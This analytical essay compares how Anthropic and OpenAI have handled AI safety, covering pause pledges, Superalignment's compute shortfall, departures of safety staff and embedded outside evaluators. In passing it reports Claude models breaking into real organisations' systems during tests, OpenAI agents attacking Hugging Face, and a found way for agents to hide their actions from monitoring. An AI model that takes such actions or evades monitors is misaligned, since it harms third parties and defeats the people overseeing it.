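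By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, 14 times what Amodei estimated in 2021 that AGI would cost. Based on figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, it still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9 billion of its investors' money. Its spending commitments exceed the 2021 estimate by much more. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term commitments at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing power, with about half due by the end of 2030.

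According to 龙, Daniela Amodei has called all this a disaster of success and wondered whether the founders might be making things worse by accident. But nobody forced them to grow this fast, and they raised far more money than they needed to stay in business. Critics have good reason to say that the founders will sell AI and take money from cloud companies to build more of it.

### Who controls the company

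Amodei left OpenAI convinced that he couldn't rely on a chief executive's promises. At Anthropic, the founders instead wrote their protections into the terms of the company's shares.

By 2023 Anthropic's founders planned to hand control of the board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside experts who would not get rich if the company did well. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees and holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The founders also have a special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Four of the seven founders can decide how to cast those votes, and a founder can sell or give away 98 percent of his or her stock before losing a say. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes the company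 for giving public shareholders no voice in how it is run.

The Trust is weaker than it first appears. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

These arrangements seem to protect Amodei from his investors. 凤凰网, translating a report from The Information, describes a private meeting in 2026 at which a director proposed a publicity campaign about AI's promise in fields such as drug discovery. Amodei refused on the spot because he thought the question this time was closer to one of human survival. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones. One investor said Amodei was more like a religious leader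 than a chief executive.

However, little protects anyone from the founders. If four of them decide a risk is worth taking and the staff agree, the Trust may not be able to stop them. By contrast, OpenAI's original design gave the last word to directors without a financial stake. In an article about the quarrel between Amodei and Altman, Fortune noted that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had called control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem", after the existential risks. Amodei's version of the company addresses his complaint about Altman but offers less to an outsider who distrusts both men.

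### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which tied the safeguards on a model to its capabilities. Its central pledge was never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. In one way this went further than the veto Amodei reportedly asked for in 2020, because it covered training and not just product releases. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the RSP, from February 2026.

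Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist, gave the reason to TIME, as quoted in Frontier Voices. He said that with AI advancing so fast, Anthropic did not feel it made sense to make "unilateral commitments... if competitors are blazing ahead." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Chris Painter of METR, which tests what AI models can do, called this a move into "triage mode". He worried that danger could rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

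Kaplan has a point. A company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, including OpenAI, which its founders had left. A rule against unsafe training matters most when it is hard to obey, and one that applies only to a company comfortably ahead will not restrain anyone in a close race.

The prospectus contains the same condition. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also finds that its business plan centres on having AI systems build better AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The plan is hard to reconcile with Amodei's 2020 memo in favour of companies that work mainly for the public good, because it means speeding up the process Amodei considers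 dangerous.

Anthropic still stopped some work in the summer of 2026, after Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This is evidence that the company could pause on its own after giving up its promise to do so. But it does little to set Anthropic apart from OpenAI, whose agents had attacked an outside company that July. OpenAI stopped some of its training too, for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A short pause after an embarrassing accident is also much easier than an open-ended one before anything has gone wrong.

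This record is strong evidence against the idea that a veto would have made OpenAI permanently cautious. Anthropic's founders wrote their own rule and had full authority to keep it, but they loosened it when keeping it put their lead at risk.

### The Pentagon's terms

The defenders' strongest evidence comes from the same month. The American defence department wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused and walked away from the deal. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two laws meant to keep risky suppliers out of government systems, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

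OpenAI took the deal instead. Altman said OpenAI's agreement kept similar limits. Amodei did not believe him, and told his staff that the episode showed "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman", as The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports. If Altman was right, the two companies differed less over principles than over whether they trusted the department to respect the contract, though Anthropic still accepted punishment rather than sign.

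Anthropic's revenue grew faster than ever in the months that followed, so the refusal does not seem to have hurt the company much. The founders could not have known that in February. A government can frighten away customers who have no interest in defence, and Anthropic was a few months from filing to go public. Most chief executives in that position would have looked for wording that let them sign.

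### Two lists

In the autumn of 2026, Amodei argued in public with the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about what kind of company Anthropic is. Each drew up a list, and thezvi sets the two lists side by side in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Calvin's list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weaker RSP. He also cites a draft bill that would have overridden much state AI law, and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' hacking was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back. Amodei replied that the first items on the list were ordinary. He cited Anthropic's support for chip export limits and for SB 53, California's AI safety law. He also listed its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, its strict filters on biology questions, its delay in releasing a model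 called Mythos, and its clash with the Pentagon.

Thezvi accepts that these decisions hurt Anthropic a lot. He adds that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways the public could not always see.

The lists contradict each other less than they seem to, because most of Calvin's complaints are about how fast Anthropic builds and how little it will bind itself, while most of Amodei's examples are about who may use a model and for what. Amodei seems to have brought his policy of building fast and releasing slowly from OpenAI, and someone who follows it can be reckless by Calvin's standards but careful by Amodei's.

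Amodei denies that safety and sales conflict much. He has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs the same thing to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Safety and sales may well align when a model follows instructions reliably, but they cannot align for everything on his list, since a company that turns away Chinese customers gives up sales. Where safety does increase sales, Altman would have had his own reasons to provide it, whether or not Amodei worked for him.

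Some of the sharpest criticism now comes from people who share the founders' fears. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. An open letter that week condemned the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good."

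### A race that the founders helped to start

All of this happened under different conditions from those the founders would have met at OpenAI. They wrote and rewrote their safety rules while competing with a company that had far more users. If they had stayed, they would have worked for the leading company, and one of its strongest competitors would not have existed.

Anthropic's founders helped to create the race. Roose, in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*, thinks that Amodei's 2017 essay on scale may have begun it, and rumours of Claude apparently hurried the launch of ChatGPT. This is a fair reply to Kaplan when he offers competition as an excuse, but it doesn't help predict what would have happened at OpenAI, because people can be to blame for a race and still behave differently without one.

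Anthropic's decision to sell AI can be explained without a race between companies. Its founders believed that safety research had to include work on the most advanced models, which cost billions regardless of who else is building them. They had already accepted this at OpenAI, where they built GPT-3 with Microsoft's computers. So the critics are probably right that OpenAI would have become a commercial company even if the founders had stayed. The race may explain how much money they went on to raise and how fast they spent it.

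The broken pledge is different, because competition was the stated reason for breaking it. In 2021 and 2022, an OpenAI that still employed the founders would have led in language models, with no competitor quite so close behind. A rule against training unsafe models would have been much less of a competitive disadvantage then than it was for Anthropic in 2026. The founders' decision to hold back Claude in 2022, before the race had properly begun, suggests that they would have kept such a rule for a while. Once Google or another company caught up, they would have faced the same problem Kaplan did.

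Competition can also make the founders look better than they would have otherwise. According to To Vima, Anthropic's brand strategy is to be the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Refusing the Pentagon helps that brand, especially when OpenAI accepts. Had the founders stayed at OpenAI, they would have had no rival to contrast themselves with, and the staff might have been less supportive than Anthropic's, whom 龙 describes as 160 people obsessed with safety in 2023.

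The founders would also have had less power at OpenAI. Amodei could refuse the defence department because he was chief executive, but at OpenAI Altman would have made the decision. Even a veto over new products might not have covered a contract to supply an existing model to the military.

For these reasons, one story from inside OpenAI may be better evidence than several from Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's translation, Amodei's safety team feared before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. The report does not explain how, and other accounts of the deal omit the delay, so the claim needs caution. If it is true, people with no formal veto delayed the most important contract in OpenAI's history over a danger that turned out not to exist. OpenAI then signed the contract, and Amodei's group used the computers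 that came with it. With more power, the founders might have caused more delays of that length and turned away some customers, but OpenAI would still have looked for investors and things to sell.

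## What happened to the safety leaders who stayed?

Anthropic's founders no longer had to persuade Altman, but people who shared their fears and stayed at OpenAI after 2020, or joined later, did. These people worked for the same company under the same chief executive, so they are the nearest thing to a comparison group for how the founders might have fared had they stayed. By the end of 2024, nearly all the best-known ones had left. Two of them had led Superalignment, a team OpenAI created in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

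| Person | Job at OpenAI | Left | Stated reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Had lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle AGI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | Started his own company |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | Thought safety had come second to products |
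| John Schulman | Co-founder | August 2024 | Wanted to do hands-on alignment research |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | October 2024 | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | 2024 | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher | November 2024 | Was alarmed by the pace of AI development |

### What they achieved

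Leike came to OpenAI in early 2021, as Anthropic's founders were leaving. His alignment team trained AI systems on human feedback, trained them to help people judge other systems' answers, and hoped eventually to train them to do alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Human feedback produced the quickest results. People choose the answer they prefer from several written by a language model. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, whereas one trained on feedback usually attempts a helpful answer. BTW Media's *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI* credits Leike with helping develop InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3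 that followed instructions, and later ChatGPT and GPT-4. Amodei's safety researchers had begun this work before the split, and OpenAI finished it after they left.

Brundage had worked on Jack Clark's policy team and stayed at OpenAI for more than six years. He writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his teams started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. He says they also drove the first several system cards, the documents in which OpenAI describes a model's dangers and the tests it ran. OpenAI had outsiders red-team GPT-4 and published a system card for it. In late 2023, the company set up a Preparedness team to measure whether new models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and it adopted rules that made releases depend on the results.

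These were achievements, and none of them needed Anthropic's founders to be there. But they also suited Altman, because human feedback turned GPT-3 into something ordinary people could use and testing made an embarrassing launch less likely. Superalignment was supposed to do research that no customer would notice for years, and it takes more power to win money and chips for that kind of work.

### Twenty percent of what?

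Altman had talked about endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he began to argue for a team inside OpenAI instead, according to the New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz that thezvi quotes. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), where Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that OpenAI had no way to control it. Training on human feedback works only while people can judge the answers, and they could not reliably judge a system much smarter than themselves. The team's four-year plan was to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then use huge amounts of computing power to expand its work.

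The plan depended on computing power. OpenAI promised 20 percent of what it had "secured to date", to be used over the four years. Farrow and Marantz estimate this was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

The promise was vague about how fast the chips would arrive. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team, who said nobody explained whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years or 5 percent a year. It could even have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the last. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, for example, the team might have expected 20,000 of them throughout, or only 5,000. If OpenAI's supply later grew to 400,000, those 5,000 would be 1.25 percent of the total.

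On every reading except the last, OpenAI seems to have fallen short. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. Its compute came through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. When the researchers asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told the New Yorker that it had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, and a researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

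OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but it did answer a letter published by United States Senator Schatz's office. The letter asked how the company would dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it would not, what the true percentage was. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied in July 2024 that the company would keep the promise over several years. OpenAI also maintained that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company rather than one team.

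The original announcement partly supports this defence. OpenAI had promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike also first said the 20 percent was for "this effort", then started to rephrase it. But the announcement also said the new team's work was in addition to OpenAI's work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't count ordinary product safety towards the 20 percent. It would have to show that other teams spent the missing compute on controlling superintelligence.

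On the most generous reading of the promise, nearly all the chips would have arrived in the fourth year. That reading can't be tested because the team lasted ten months, and such a schedule would have been useless to researchers who needed chips in the first year. Leike told the New Yorker that the announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool." Altman had also used a promise to keep Dario Amodei in 2018, and in both cases the person who stayed later decided he had been misled.

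### How the team ended

Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. According to some reports, he led Superalignment remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it. They thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence at OpenAI to win arguments about chips. Five of them said the chip shortage got worse from then on.

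One person told Kahn that the shortage had existed from the start. The accounts can both be true, since the shortage could have worsened, but the early shortage matters more for judging the leavers' prospects had they stayed. During the team's first four months, Sutskever, a co-founder, was chief scientist and a director. None of the leavers had ever held so strong a position at OpenAI, yet he apparently couldn't get the company to deliver what it had just publicly promised.

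In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. A source told Kahn that a lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike's relations with Altman were getting worse. In February 2024, many employees learned from the press that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip company. Altman said at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike urged him in a message not to suggest falsely that they had approved the plan.

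Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial." Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

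Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep raising the standard of its safety work. They wanted close testing of the models it was building and "harmony of safety and capabilities". This is a defensible view of safety, since researchers can learn much more by studying existing systems than by guessing about future ones. It also favours the work OpenAI had supported all along. The company had safety staff outside Superalignment too, which a TIME profile of Leike, copied on Longterm Wiki, describes as the most ambitious of three safety teams.

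### Counting the departures

Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

He had quit in April, so he was partly counting from outside the company, and he did not say how many people OpenAI had hired. But Goldman's article names eleven of those who left, including Kokotajlo, so most of the roughly 14 departures are documented. That is far above ordinary turnover, since a group of 30 that normally lost 15 percent of its members a year would lose about three in eight months.

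Why they left is harder to establish than how many left. Kokotajlo suspected that most of his colleagues shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Schulman, one of the eleven, denied leaving over a lack of support. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. He joined Anthropic and left after five months.

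OpenAI's exit agreements make such statements harder to interpret. Until May 2024, departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Sutskever's polite farewell came before OpenAI had changed the terms, so we can infer little about his opinion from it. Schulman wrote his after the company had told senators it would not enforce most of these promises, so his deserves more weight, though a co-founder has other reasons to be kind.

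Brundage's departure in October 2024 was also friendly. He wrote that working at OpenAI was one of the most useful things most people could do, but that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He didn't think the company's leaders would find this controversial. He accepted that a company must limit some of what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too tight for him. Kokotajlo complained more bitterly about the same thing, describing a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and the growing influence of the communications and lobbying staff. Fortune (2024) noted that others at OpenAI had run into trouble over what they wanted to publish.

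OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its economists went to work for the new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Obsolete's *End of an Era* called Brundage one of the last of an old guard of safety and governance staff. Rosie Campbell, who worked for him, left soon afterwards. In a farewell message that Gwern archived, she wrote that she was glad OpenAI had supported "neglected, slightly weird" policy research but couldn't see a place to continue it.

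Campbell gave a similar account in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she said the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products. It also reports that she learned of the end of Superalignment and AGI Readiness together, at the end of 2024. This is probably a mistake by her or the reporter, since Kahn wrote about the end of Superalignment the week it happened. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

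The turnover continued after 2024. Johannes Heidecke, who replaced Weng as head of safety systems, left in July 2026 as OpenAI merged safety with research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places the merger in a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it would give safety staff an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). He may be right, since Dario Amodei had influence partly because he ran research, and the new structure puts one vice president in charge of both research and safety.

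In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The researchers suspected OpenAI was punishing them for raising concerns and working closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*.

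Anthropic has also had a resignation over safety. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles really guided its actions. If people also leave the company the founders control, the founders would not have kept everyone at OpenAI by staying.

### How good is the comparison?

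Most of the safety leaders who stayed were less senior than Anthropic's founders. Kokotajlo was a researcher and Brundage an adviser, while Dario Amodei shared control of OpenAI's research. The record of those who stayed therefore probably understates what the founders could have achieved by staying. Sutskever is the exception that weakens this inference, because he outranked all of the founders and his team still lacked resources.

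The leavers also ran the work that the rest of the company depended on. Leike had to ask other people for chips, and Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told Leike's team no. If Amodei, who used to have McGrew's job, had kept it, Leike would have been asking a man who shared his fears. This is the clearest way that the leavers could have changed what happened to Superalignment by staying, and it again suggests that the stayers' record is too pessimistic a guide. But anyone in that job also wants chips for the next model. Amodei had wanted to train on all 10,000 of Microsoft's chips at once, and he might have turned Leike down too.

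Anthropic's founders planned their departure and resigned together, while Kokotajlo's colleagues gave up one by one. A joint threat to resign from the people who built GPT-3 would have frightened Altman more than any single resignation in 2024, so the safety leaders who stayed again look weaker than the founders would have been. That advantage would have shrunk as OpenAI grew, because a dozen people were a large part of a company with around 100 employees but not of one with many hundreds.

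The safety leaders who stayed were in a weak position partly because of the split. OpenAI had just lost its most powerful advocates of caution, so it would be circular to use the failures of those who stayed as proof that those advocates would have failed too.

Differences in temperament bias the comparison the other way. People who stayed after 2020, or joined knowing about the split, presumably thought they could work with Altman, and several did for years, including Leike for more than three and Brundage for more than six. The Amodeis had already shouted at him in a conference room, and they probably would not have stayed until 2024.

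Anthropic made it easier to leave OpenAI in 2024, so that year's departures were less inevitable than they look. An unhappy researcher could move to a well-funded company that did the same research, as Leike and Schulman did. Without Anthropic, they might have stayed longer. But the other five people in the table went elsewhere, so most of the leading departures did not depend on Anthropic. Having somewhere to go should also have made complaints from the safety leaders who stayed more effective. If they still got only 1 or 2 percent of the compute, Anthropic's founders might have done no better had they stayed at OpenAI with no such company to join.

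These biases affect different things, so they don't cancel out neatly. The record of the safety leaders who stayed probably understates how much influence Anthropic's founders would have had over OpenAI's chips and research, and overstates how long they would have kept it.

### Would the 2024 departures still have happened?

The later departures would not have involved exactly the same people. If Anthropic's founders had stayed, Leike's predecessor, Paul Christiano, might have stayed too. The more useful question is whether a similar number of safety researchers would have given up on OpenAI by the end of 2024.

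The safety leaders who stayed had several reasons to leave later. They were short of chips, OpenAI was turning towards products, and Altman had come out of the 2023 crisis stronger. Kokotajlo said that he had begun to think about leaving before the crisis, and that the removal of directors who cared about AGI safety "sealed the deal". If Anthropic's founders had stayed, they could have done most about the chip shortage and least about the commercial pressure, since they had helped to create the models that OpenAI was selling.

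If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI without new powers, the other safety leaders would probably still have left, perhaps earlier. Amodei could have given some chips to the safety researchers, but Altman could have overruled him, and another broken promise would have given Amodei a good reason to resign. He would have taken many of the researchers with him. OpenAI might have lost its safety staff in one large wave in 2022 or 2023 rather than one by one in 2024.

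If Anthropic's founders had stayed on their own terms, the departures would have been easier to avoid. Amodei could have used his veto over releases to hold up a launch until the safety team had the compute it needed. He could also have told the board directly, in the summer of 2023, that OpenAI was not keeping a promise it had made weeks earlier. Some researchers would still have left for the reasons Brundage gave, because a veto would not have made OpenAI a good place to publish criticism of the company.

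## How did having Anthropic as a rival change OpenAI?

If Anthropic's founders had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some strong-willed employees and had one fewer competitor. Dario Amodei thinks Anthropic has been good for the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and other companies copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. When people choose to work at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the company they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few people have done this, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. But he concedes that this works best when Anthropic is the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

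By his own account, then, Anthropic should have made OpenAI both more careful and faster. There is better evidence that it made OpenAI faster.

### Products, contracts and the stock market

The rush to release ChatGPT is still the clearest case of Altman setting a launch date because of Anthropic, though many people assume there have been others. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". This is an outsider's impression, and close release dates are weak evidence that one company is responding to the other, because both release models so often. If each released six a year on random dates, about a fifth of Anthropic's releases would still fall within a week of one of OpenAI's.

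The evidence about coding tools is stronger. In late 2025, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its program for writing software. Reuters reports that OpenAI has since moved more resources into its own coding product, Codex, and redoubled its focus on business software. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's chief revenue officer had tried to reassure employees demoralised by Anthropic's growth. The article quotes nobody who made the decision about Codex, but the two products compete so directly that it is hard to doubt Claude Code influenced it.

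International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026) relays a WIRED report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, after finding that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. WIRED's sources said OpenAI had also tested Claude on coding, creative writing and safety, and used the results to adjust its own models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry and helped improve safety. If the sources are right, Claude directly influenced OpenAI's models and could have made them more cautious in some ways.

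OpenAI's wider turn towards business customers is harder to attribute to Anthropic. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation* described the new OpenAI Deployment Company, which would send engineers into businesses to build AI systems for them. Anthropic had shown how much businesses would pay, but OpenAI would have wanted those customers anyway to help cover its computing bills.

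The Pentagon contract is also ambiguous evidence of Anthropic's influence. OpenAI made its deal in February 2026 as Anthropic was refusing one, and Amodei accused Altman of exploiting the dispute. But Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, notes that OpenAI had removed its explicit bans on military and warfare uses in 2024. OpenAI had therefore been willing to consider such work for about two years before Anthropic's refusal gave it an opening.

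Reuters' best evidence that OpenAI was hurrying comes from its plans to list on the stock market. Both companies believed that whichever listed first could influence how investors valued AI companies. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI announced its own a week later. Three people said Altman had clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready so quickly. He reportedly told her to figure it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Another person said the leadership had since agreed on the timing, and Altman said on CNBC that he did not want to rush.

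Altman later backed up that statement and had ruled out a 2026 listing by mid-September, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* (2026). Anthropic went public while OpenAI stayed private. Competition had sped up OpenAI's preparations, but it did not force Altman to go ahead with the listing.

### Safety rules and tests

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its own rules for testing models, the Preparedness Framework. Amodei's theory predicts both the order and the short gap.

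OpenAI was not necessarily copying Anthropic's policy. Both companies signed voluntary safety commitments, as Goldman mentions, so governments were pressing both for something similar. OpenAI also had Miles Brundage and others who had worked on testing models before release. It would probably have written similar rules eventually, though Anthropic's policy made it more awkward to have none.

OpenAI also had less reason to promise to pause after Anthropic dropped its own promise in version 3.0 of its policy. Goldman thinks competition is weakening the safety rules at both companies.

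In 2025 the two companies also evaluated the safety of each other's models. A competitor has the skill to find faults and no reason to overlook them, but it needs the other company's permission to run the tests. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude that August, it said it would still allow access for safety evaluation and benchmarking, without explaining how. Had Anthropic's founders stayed at OpenAI, they could have tested its models more thoroughly, because they would have had the training data and the unreleased versions, but they would have had to report their findings to Altman.

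Amodei's theory about recruits should have worked best for Jan Leike's team at OpenAI, because its members could have gone to Anthropic. It did worst there, since the team still did not get the chips it wanted.

### Altman's promise to match Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a race to the top came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called on companies to improve their models more slowly and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), they would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

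The same day, Altman called the commitment "a great idea, and we will do the same" in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026). He named Amodei and repeated the phrase "employee-like access", so there is little doubt about what he was responding to.

He also wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, which is believable because the company had already tried something similar. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Among other flaws, they found a way for AI agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI could redact sensitive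 information from the researchers' public summary. OpenAI therefore already had the idea of embedded evaluators before Amodei's essay, but the essay probably led Altman to promise more access than he otherwise would have.

OpenAI then delivered less than he had promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the limits of each agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the length of their pilots.

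| Organisation | Announced arrangement | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Access and resources to be agreed | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff they may interview |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
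| Goodfire | "Deep access" to models and systems | OpenAI and Goodfire have not defined "deep access" |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral critic. But Apollo's and Transluce's announcements confirm that the arrangements are pilots lasting weeks or months, whereas Anthropic had promised permanent access.

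Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed later in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He worries that the company is backing away from Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the programme, because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

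Competition may also help explain why evaluators' access is so narrow. The Straits Times notes that AI companies fear evaluators could carry their secrets to competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. A company that distrusts Anthropic might therefore hesitate to give METR free access to its offices, although none of this suggests that METR would leak anything.

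Sceptics doubt that the September promises had much to do with caution. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative argues that such regulation would protect both established companies from newcomers. These are good reasons to distrust a slowdown that the companies design themselves, but they explain less well the promise to admit outside evaluators, who could find embarrassing faults. Altman also had a simpler reason to agree. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so refusing inspectors would have looked terrible.

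### Why OpenAI paused its training

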